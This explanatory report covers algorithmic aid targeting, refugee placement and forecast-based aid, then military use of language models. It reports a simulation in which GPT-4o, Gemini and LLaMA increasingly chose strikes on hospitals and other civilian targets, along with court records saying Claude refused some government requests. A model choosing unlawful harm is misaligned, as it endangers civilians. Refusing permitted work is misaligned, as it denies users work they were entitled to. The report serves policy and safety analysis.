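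Later survey data partly support the World Bank. Alhawarin and Selwaness (2026), in *Does Social Protection in Jordan Ensure Coverage for Vulnerable Groups?*, found that the poorest tenth of Jordanian households were the most likely to receive social assistance. But their 2025 survey implies that only about 84,550 Jordanian households received any, while official records show 191,426 on Takaful alone in 2024. They suspect that many respondents did not recognise the programme by the name used in the question. A survey that misses more than half of the recipients will count many of them as wrongly excluded.

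Budget limits probably excluded more people than any indicator. Human Rights Watch's *Jordan Should Take Social Protection All the Way* (2023) reports that about 580,000 households were below the poverty line in 2022, while the programme expected to reach about 120,000 in 2023. Even with a perfect ranking, the programme would have left out 79 percent of poor households. At its 2024 size, and with the same number of poor households, it would have left out 67 percent, though other programmes helped some of those households.

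### Whether to rank people at all

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan and the World Bank to stop ranking people by poverty and instead pay everyone in broad groups, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. Officials can check a birth certificate more easily than a family's wealth, and with less personal data. By one estimate, modest benefits of this kind would cost 280 million dinars in the first year, under 1 percent of Jordan's economy, rising to slightly above 2 percent by 2035.

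The World Bank says it supports universal protection as a long-term goal, but considers targeting cost-effective for governments with little money. The Togo evaluation supports this argument when the budget is fixed. Dividing $4 million among all 154,238 registrants would give each person about $26, while paying only 29 percent of them would give each recipient about $89. In a simulation that assumed a dollar matters more to a poorer person, every targeting method could do more good than equal payments to all, provided that the government chose a suitable number of recipients.

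The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the budget is fixed. Human Rights Watch cites the International Labour Organization and others, who argue that governments can raise or redirect money for universal benefits. Voters may also be more willing to pay for a benefit that their own children receive. An agency with a fixed donation has to ration it in an emergency, but a government planning social security for the next decade has more choice.

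The World Bank has continued to defend Jordan's programme, calling it a "shining example" in *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) and crediting digital payments with reducing errors. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reports that Jordan planned to launch a new social registry by June 2026, six months late, and had begun work on interim arrangements for complaints.

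### Matching refugees to places

Resettlement programmes also use software to decide where refugees will live after a country has agreed to admit them. Let pᵢⱼ be the predicted chance that someone in family i finds work in town j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the family goes there and 0 if not. The software chooses the placements that maximise the sum of pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ over all families and towns. Each family must go to exactly one town, no town may receive more people than it has room for, and xᵢⱼ must be 0 where a town lacks something the family needs, such as a dialysis clinic or an interpreter.

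Treating each family as a single unit keeps its members together. If a family has relatives in a particular town, the developers can assign it there in advance. They can also rule out towns the family refuses, or add points for those it prefers.

Suppose two towns each have room for one family, with these predicted chances of finding work:

| | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 60% | 50% |
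| Family B | 55% | 20% |

If officials place family A first, they will send it to town 1, and the two families' chances will add up to 80 points. Sending family A to town 2 and family B to town 1 raises the total to 105. Family B gains 35 points, but family A loses 10 for the benefit of strangers. A constraint that no family may lose more than five points would protect family A but prevent the overall gain of 25 points.

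Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues tested algorithmic placement of refugees on past American and Swiss data in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018). They estimated that it would have raised refugee employment by roughly 40 to 70 percent compared with actual placements. But this was a simulation, and selecting placements by their predicted benefit tends to favor those whose benefit has been overestimated. Sending many people with similar skills to one town could also make it harder for them to find work. A trial that randomly assigned some families by algorithm and others by the usual method would give better evidence. Swiss authorities announced a pilot of algorithmic placement in 2018.

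Critics object to using employment as the objective because it gives the program little basis for choosing where to place people who are unlikely to work. If an elderly couple has a 2 percent chance of a job in every town, the program can put them anywhere without changing the total. They may get whatever place is left over, far from anyone who speaks their language. The American data recorded whether refugees had a job 90 days after arrival, a measure that favours quick jobs over language classes or retraining. Employment is an attractive objective because governments record it, whereas few record loneliness or safety. Asking families to rank the towns would bring in some of what employment data omit, although people who have never seen the country may need help to choose.

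### Releasing money on a forecast

Aid agencies can also act before a disaster. *AI For Human Security* (Corrigan, 2024) describes how the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) uses machine learning to forecast extreme weather and automatically allocates resources to an area when the forecast passes a set threshold. Agreeing on the threshold beforehand avoids arguments about funding as a flood develops.

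The earlier cost rule for thresholds also sets the trigger for early action. If acting early costs C and would prevent losses of L, a false alarm costs C and a miss costs L − C. Acting is therefore worthwhile when the forecast probability is at least C/L. If cash and sandbags cost $100,000 and would prevent $250,000 of losses, the threshold is 40 percent.

Agencies can use past forecasts to compare triggers. Suppose a district had 20 floods in 100 rainy seasons, and two possible triggers would have performed as follows:

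| | Lenient trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Times money is released | 30 | 14 |
| Floods caught | 16 | 11 |
| False alarms | 14 | 3 |
| Floods missed | 4 | 9 |

Given the costs above, the lenient trigger would cost $3 million in total and prevent $4 million of losses, for a net benefit of $1 million. The strict trigger would cost $1.4 million and prevent $2.75 million of losses, for a net benefit of $1.35 million. The lenient trigger would be better only if early action prevented more than $320,000 of losses per flood.

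This calculation treats money spent on a false alarm as wasted, but a poor family can still buy food with cash it receives before a flood that never comes. If such cash keeps 60 percent of its value, the net benefit rises to $1.84 million for the lenient trigger and $1.53 million for the strict one, which reverses their ranking. Evacuations, however, leave little of value after a false alarm, and people may ignore the next warning. An agency might therefore send cash on a weak forecast but wait for a stronger one before asking people to leave their homes.

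A trigger based on river levels will also miss a flood that starts when an embankment breaks. Families hit by that flood need help just as much as those hit by a flood the model predicted, so the agency should keep some money that staff can release without a trigger.

### Limits on collecting data

More data usually make a ranking more accurate, but a list of people in need can put them in danger. In a conflict, a register of names, locations, religions and family ties could help an armed group find its opponents. Suppose recording each household's religion would reduce the exclusion error in the first example from 40 to 37 percent, so that the model would find 60 more of the households in greatest need. An agency that treats safety as a constraint would still refuse to collect the information if a warring party might obtain it and use it to persecute a minority.

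Consent does not fully solve this problem. The World Bank said that Takaful applicants must agree before officials use their government records. Human Rights Watch doubts that this consent is meaningful, because the fund cannot assess an application without the records and a hungry family can hardly refuse. It also cites a report that the Jordanian government used personal data held by telecom companies to discourage protests in 2018. When Human Rights Watch published its findings, Jordan's parliament was still considering a data protection law.

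In Togo, Aiken and colleagues obtained consent from the people they surveyed before linking their answers to phone records. They then used the model to score every subscriber in a dataset of 5.8 million phone numbers. They replaced the numbers with codes and restricted access, but they acknowledge that others can often re-identify some of the people in such data.

Fingerprints and iris scans are a greater risk because people cannot change them. Agencies use them to stop anyone from collecting aid twice and to recognise people who have lost their papers. The ICRC's 2019 biometrics policy allows their use in distributing aid but bars the organisation from building a central biometric database for that purpose. Recipients instead keep their biometric data on a card, which they can return or destroy. The ICRC therefore has no such data to hand over if a government or armed group demands it. However,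 a card is less effective than a central database at catching someone who registers twice under different names.

The ICRC's handbook on data protection recognises that people who depend on aid often cannot freely consent, and tells organisations to use another legal basis when they can't. Organisations would then have to justify collecting the data instead of relying on a signature. The UN's 2018 personal data principles require its agencies to specify why they need data, collect only what that purpose requires, and transfer data only if the recipient will protect them properly. The UN's 2022 principles on AI add that software should not take over decisions that affect people's fundamental rights, which could well include refusing food aid.

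These rules bind only the organisations that adopted them, so they do not apply to a government that runs its own cash programme, even if a UN agency advises it. They also cannot protect data once another party has it. In 2021, Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar data that Bangladesh and the UN refugee agency had collected from Rohingya refugees, who had fled Myanmar's army. The agency said it had asked the refugees for permission, but most of the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had told them Myanmar would receive their data.

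## Written rules for language models in military work

Aid agencies write their data protection rules in ordinary language for people to follow, and developers can now give software rules in the same form. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language, so a developer can type "do not recommend attacks on hospitals" into its instructions. The designers of the ethical governor turned their rules into formulas first, but a lawyer could read those formulas and work out which attacks they would block. The effect of an instruction to a language model depends on how the model responds to the wording of each request, which testers can find out only by trying many requests.

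### Where a written rule can go

A supplier can train its model to decline to pick targets for weapons that fire without human approval. The rule then exists only as a tendency spread across the model's billions of parameters, so nobody can delete it like a line of text. To change it, the supplier has to train the model further or replace it.

The rule can also go into the operating instructions, which the application adds before each user's request. Whoever builds the targeting application usually writes these instructions and can change them in minutes without telling the supplier. A separate program, called a filter, can check requests and answers against the rule and record or block them. Whoever runs the computers can adjust the filter or turn it off. Finally, the supplier can put the rule in its contract, usually as part of a usage policy. The contract binds the customer but has no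 effect on the model, and lawyers and judges interpret it.

An analyst might ask the model to rank 40 vehicles by military importance. If drones then attack the top ten without further approval, the request was part of what the rule forbids, but its wording doesn't show this. The trained tendency, the operating instructions and the filter all depend on the text that reaches the model, so they would probably let the request through. The contract covers this use, but the supplier can object only if somebody tells it what happened.

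Rules in different places can also conflict. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes an example from 2025. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic did not object to the agency's work and helped fix the problem.

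National security users have a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, with fewer built-in limits. The commercial version has filters that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. On Claude Gov, the filter only gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the District Court, these prohibitions were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

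### What models chose in a simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how language models behave without any reminder of the law. The study used the general-purpose versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google DeepMind's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

In each simulation, six copies of one model controlled six invented countries for 14 one-day turns. The story began with a surprise attack by Oceana on its neighbour Eastland, whose powerful partner Paxon had not yet joined the fighting. Every turn, each copy read a summary of events, chose up to three actions from a list of 30, and could send any number of messages to other countries. Half the actions were non-violent, such as peace talks or sanctions. The other 15 were strikes, with five on military targets such as airbases, five on dual-use targets (those serving both soldiers and civilians) such as bridges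 and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

Drinkall measured legal risk by counting strikes on civilian targets, which appear to breach the principle of distinction, and strikes on dual-use targets, which may be lawful after a careful assessment.

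| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Turns 1–4 with a civilian strike | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Turns 10–14 with a civilian strike | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, not counting messages. If they used all of them, LLaMA chose a civilian target about once in 73 actions and Gemini about once in 280. Simulations with any civilian strikes had about five on average, whichever model was used. The models differed mainly in how often they started attacking civilians, and much less in how many strikes followed. Retaliation might explain this, since all six countries ran on the same model and could see one another's public actions, but the study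 did not examine why the models chose these targets.

With only 30 simulations per model, the estimates are imprecise. Gemini's 17 percent represents five simulations, and the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 34 percent. The difference in civilian strikes between Gemini and LLaMA was statistically significant, but GPT-4o's count could not be reliably distinguished from either of theirs. Region made no clear difference to civilian strikes, although Gemini and LLaMA struck more dual-use targets in some regions than in others.

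To measure moral risk, Drinkall assigned a fixed number of expected deaths to each type of strike on a civilian or dual-use target, adapting the military practice of setting casualty cut-off values. Each number was the average death toll of three of the deadliest comparable events in a conflict database. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, one on a railway station as 30 and one on a hospital as 210. The average number of expected deaths per strike on such targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the war to 27.7 in the last five.

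These death counts are rough. A single event with 471 deaths accounts for most of the hospital figure, which would otherwise be 80. The paper also gives two versions of the list of civilian targets. One includes a commercial airport where the other has a school, and the death count for a refugee camp is 86 in one and 64 in the other. The list of actions given to the models described the harm in words, without numbers, so the models chose actions without being told how many deaths to expect. Drinkall recommends using the figures only to compare models.

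### What the simulation leaves out

The models' instructions were to consider their country's objectives and to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives. The instructions included nothing about the law of war. The results therefore reflect tendencies the models acquired in training, and do not show whether a written rule would have changed them. A researcher could test this by adding a one-sentence rule to the instructions and rerunning the simulations.

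A filter could have prevented every civilian strike in this simulation, because a developer would only have had to delete five items from the list. Real targets do not come labelled "refugee camp", and the study tested only whether models would choose a target they had been told was civilian, not whether they could recognise one. If a model had ordered the strike on the school in Minab because of the school's outdated classification, the study's method would have counted it as an attack on a military target.

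Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many violent options may have encouraged aggression. The study also had no human comparison, so it is unclear whether officers given the same list would have done better. Even so, testers can use the finding that civilian strikes rose over time. Another benchmark, which Drinkall attributes to Mavi and colleagues (2025), gives models unlawful orders and counts how many they refuse. A model could do well on that test and still choose to strike a hospital on the twelfth day of a war that was going badly.

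The three models tested did not include Claude, and newer models have since replaced all three. The models differed too much for an army to assume that results for one apply to another, or to a later version. It would have to test the exact version it planned to use, with its own operating instructions, over as many turns as a real planning session might last.

### Claude in the Maven Smart System

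By early 2026, US forces were using Claude in the campaign against Iran as part of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that combined intelligence for the campaign. Most public information about this comes from a few unnamed people who spoke to the *Washington Post*. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report. Two of the sources said that, as planners prepared the campaign, Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, gave exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The system also analysed the results of strikes. Sources said that much of the US military used it daily, and that this was its first use in a large-scale war.

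The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds details from the *Guardian*. Palantir's system reportedly suggests which weapon to use, based on stock levels and how well each weapon has worked on similar targets. It also reportedly automatically assesses whether a strike would have a legal basis. More than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven by May 2025.

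These reports describe Maven as a whole and do not establish which tasks Claude performed. Claude might have ranked the targets, or only summarised intelligence that other software then ranked. The reports also do not show how many of the first day's targets came from the system, or how many of its suggestions officers rejected. If Claude did help with the legal assessments, its operating instructions would matter a great deal, as would any information it had beyond the targeting database, which had outdated information on the school in Minab.

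The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the *Washington Post*, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Stan's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike on the school. This is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude. Claude may not have been the only language model involved. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's claim that US forces used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in attacks on Iran.

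Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would probably not have covered any of the reported tasks. The military says people made the final decisions, so Maven was a decision-support system, however little time they had. A rule about autonomous weapons does not limit how many targets a model may suggest or require anyone to check them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for about two years. It gave the company a security clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, while discussing a new use of Claude, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

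Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

The government held that it alone should decide which lawful uses to make of a tool it had bought. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.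 The District Court later observed that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next day, Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's under secretaries, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close here".

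### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, violating the company's right to free speech. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude during military operations, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model after delivering it. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

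The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during a war (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

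The appeals court applied a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulation, even without bad intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this reading of "manipulate" was broader than Congress had intended, according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative opinion column in PJ Media.

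Where Anthropic had put its rules mattered in both cases. Lin emphasised that the restrictions on military use existed only in the contract, while the appeals court focused on restrictions trained into Claude. According to the appeals record, as reported by PJ Media, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. But Lin cited unrebutted evidence that, apart from the negotiations over restrictions, Anthropic's government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. Reconciling these accounts requires knowing how often Claude refused and which version was involved, since the commercial version has limits that Claude Gov does not.

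The government also worried that Anthropic could secretly train its own policy judgements into a future model. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but tests reveal only the refusals that their prompts trigger. A model that refused none of 300 varied test prompts might still refuse 1 percent of similar requests in use. However, the same uncertainty applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

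Most suppliers train their models to decline some requests, so the appeals court's reading of "manipulate" could apply to almost any supplier. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, warned in a filing on 20 October that developers would avoid safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

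On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A think tank aligned with Trump opposed the request, citing Anthropic's statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still use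 it.

### What other suppliers accepted

A memorandum that Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". He told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had. He was negotiating at the time, so his claim is weak evidence of what the others thought, but Drinkall reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta had already removed bans on military use from their policies. Google, OpenAI and xAI all won Pentagon contracts in 2025.

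OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a leaked memorandum to his staff, described by the District Court, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just replaced his company, so his opinion needs independent support. A technical layer could in principle do more than Anthropic's contract, which depended on the customer's honesty, but only if it blocked specific requests and the Pentagon could not turn it off without OpenAI's agreement. A layer that only recorded risk scores, like the filter on Claude Gov, would not prevent anything.

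### What suppliers know about their models

Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of "how these particular models behave" and was not questioning the military's expertise. Drinkall's simulations partly support this argument. Civilian strikes were ten times as common in the last five turns as in the first four, so a buyer who ran only short tests could easily have missed the problem. A supplier that has tested its model for months is more likely to know about such tendencies.

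But the Pentagon can run long tests too, and it knows much more than the supplier about the system that uses the model. Anthropic does not know what data Maven gives Claude or what officers do with the answers. Amodei's uncertainty about the school strike means that his company could not learn even from the case where a failure would have mattered most.

The supplier's knowledge is therefore a good reason to require that it disclose its test results, and a good reason for it to refuse to sell a model for a task the model fails at. This knowledge does not justify a permanent ban, because a later model may do the task well. It is also less relevant to surveillance. Anthropic can say how often Claude collects too much information, but an AI company has no special authority on the political question of whether the law protects Americans enough from surveillance.

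### Whether elected governments should decide

Officials answer to voters and courts for how they use force, while a company answers mainly to its owners. If suppliers set the limits, what an army may do would depend on which company won the contract. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call them in real time to get an exception to the company's limits. If that is accurate, officers might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

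A contract that permits "all lawful uses" leaves most of the specification unwritten, including the confidence threshold for an attack and the weight given to civilian deaths. Pentagon lawyers and commanders settle these questions, usually in secret. Voters had little say in the policy, which came from a secretary's memorandum rather than an act of Congress.

The government's authority over the use of force also does not entitle it to a particular company's product. It can usually buy from a competitor, as Lin pointed out, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. Switching becomes harder once an army depends on one model. According to a source quoted by the *Washington Post*, the military relied so heavily on the system that the government might have used its legal powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. An army that wants to make its own rules therefore needs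 to be able to replace any supplier's model quickly, which means trying its operating instructions and tests on the alternatives in advance.

Congress could limit autonomous weapons by law, including by setting the error rates that a system must achieve in tests before it may fire without approval. Suppliers would provide evidence, and elected representatives would decide how much risk to accept. Such a law would apply to every supplier's models, whereas Anthropic's limit applied only to Claude and only while the Pentagon accepted it.

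## Arranging human oversight when machines work faster than people

A ban on weapons that fire without human approval protects people only if the person approving can recognise a mistake and has time to refuse. Witnesses at a US congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that these conditions are always met. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times. She said that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine.

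Human oversight covers all the ways people set limits on a system, approve or stop its actions, and review those actions afterwards, so approving each action is only one form of it.

### Approval, supervision, advance limits and review

Requiring a person to approve each action prevents an attack if that person refuses or does not respond. Each approval takes time, and the reviewer needs separate evidence to check the system's recommendation.

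Under supervision, the system acts unless somebody stops it, so a distracted supervisor lets the attack go ahead. Most cases need no intervention, but the supervisor has to watch continuously to notice the exceptions quickly. Suppose a drone displays its chosen target for 12 seconds before it dives, and a supervisor needs eight seconds to check the picture and press "stop". One person can supervise one drone, but if three drones choose targets at the same moment, that person can check only one.

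Commanders can also set limits beforehand on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Doing so takes no time during the attack, but the commander must already know what else in the area could match the target profile. The target type determines which objects the weapon could mistake for a target, and the area and duration determine how many of them it will encounter. Even if the software performs badly, a limit of four attacks prevents the weapon from hitting more than four wrong objects.

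These limits depend on the judgment of the person who sets them. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July. According to a *New York Times* investigation, operators directed the drone towards the station, and the drone's software then chose the exact target, apparently some propane tanks. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls this a weapon with no human involvement. But if the investigation is right, people made the most important decision when they sent the drone to a petrol station.

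Military writers often call approval "human in the loop", supervision "human on the loop" and operation without either "human out of the loop". Outlook India notes that these are not universally agreed legal categories. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, points out that one system can have several modes that need different amounts of human input, so a single term does not always describe a whole weapon.

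Review afterwards cannot help the people an attack has harmed, but reviewers can take weeks and look for patterns across many cases. They need records of what data the system received, what it displayed, what the operator did and whom the attack hit. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. War on the Rocks warns that armed forces cannot learn from mistakes in this way if nobody can trace how an AI system nominated a target. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, similarly said at the hearing that small changes in the input can greatly change what a statistical system recommends, and that the reasons can be hard to reconstruct.

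At the same hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how much the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties should state whether AI was involved. The Pentagon's inspector general had found in May that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The Pentagon was therefore neglecting the review of strikes after they happen, the one kind of oversight that does not have to work as fast as the machine.

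### Air defence and the Patriot shootdowns

Air defence shows why armed forces sometimes give up approving each action. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, which will arrive in 50 seconds. If the ship must launch an interceptor at least 20 seconds before impact, the crew have 30 seconds to identify the missile and decide whether to fire. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew have three seconds for each. Crews can therefore switch some defences to a mode that engages anything meeting preset criteria. War on the Rocks calls this the closest precedent for AI targeting, but stresses that these defences work only within narrow limits that people set beforehand.

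The arrangement depends on criteria that match the threat and few other things. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American ground-based air defence system Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the shootdowns partly to failures in automatic tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

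The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to base. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria covered the many such missiles in use around the world, and investigators thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

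A person did approve this launch, but the approval could not make up for the badly drawn criteria because nearly everything the crew knew about the aircraft came from the same system. The investigators thought if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

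The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition had flown 41,000 sorties in a theatre with up to 60 Patriot units. That gave the units millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so an error rate of one in a million would have been enough to cause several shootdowns. The board thought largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews in Iraq were not facing, and recommended giving operators more control.

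More control helps only if operators use it well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an airliner after disbelieving correct data from their own ship. Their mistake was the opposite of the one in the Tornado case, so telling operators to trust machines less, which might have saved the Tornado, would not have saved the airliner.

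### A time budget for reviewers

When a decision can wait minutes or hours, an army can calculate whether human approval is realistic. Ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks have 4,800 minutes between them. At 20 minutes a case, they can review 240 cases. If the software produces 1,000 cases, they have 4.8 minutes for each.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 percent of mistakes when they have 20 minutes but only 20 percent when they have 4.8 minutes. The table compares four ways to run the shift, assuming for simplicity that reviewers never reject a correct proposal.

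| Arrangement | Wrong actions that go ahead | Correct actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers check all 1,000 cases quickly | 80 | 900 |
| 42 reviewers check all 1,000 cases slowly | 40 | 900 |
| Ten reviewers check 240 random cases slowly, and the rest go ahead unchecked | 86 | 900 |
| Ten reviewers check 240 random cases slowly, and the rest do not go ahead | 10 | 216 |

Stopping the unchecked cases gives the same share of wrong actions as quadrupling the staff, about 4 percent, but it also prevents three-quarters of the correct ones. How much that matters depends on the decision. An army that attacks 216 targets instead of 900 may fight a slower war, but an aid agency with the same numbers would leave 684 qualifying families without help.

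Hurried reviewers will also reject some correct proposals. If they reject a tenth of the 900 correct ones, they block 90 correct actions to prevent 20 wrong ones.

War on the Rocks applies similar arithmetic to the American campaign against Iran, where 1,000 strikes in 24 hours would leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is the average interval between strikes, not necessarily the time anyone spent on one. Ten teams working in parallel around the clock could have spent more than 14 minutes on each target, and planners could have examined fixed sites long before the war. POST reports a Ukrainian claim that the DELTA battle management system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. This is one every 43 seconds, but the work was presumably spread across many units.

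To judge whether review was possible, outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed targets and how many targets each approved per hour. Armed forces rarely publish these figures. An Israeli officer did report a time of 20 seconds per target for Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

Time is also less useful than the right information. The hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader who saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had only moments to decide, but he could see the man's face, whereas an analyst with 20 minutes and a score based on phone records might never have learned of the wedding.

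### Experiments on automation bias

The catch rates in the table are invented, but researchers have measured how people respond to a machine's advice. They look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt. They also look for the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it.

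Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest such experiment in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds, each showing a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

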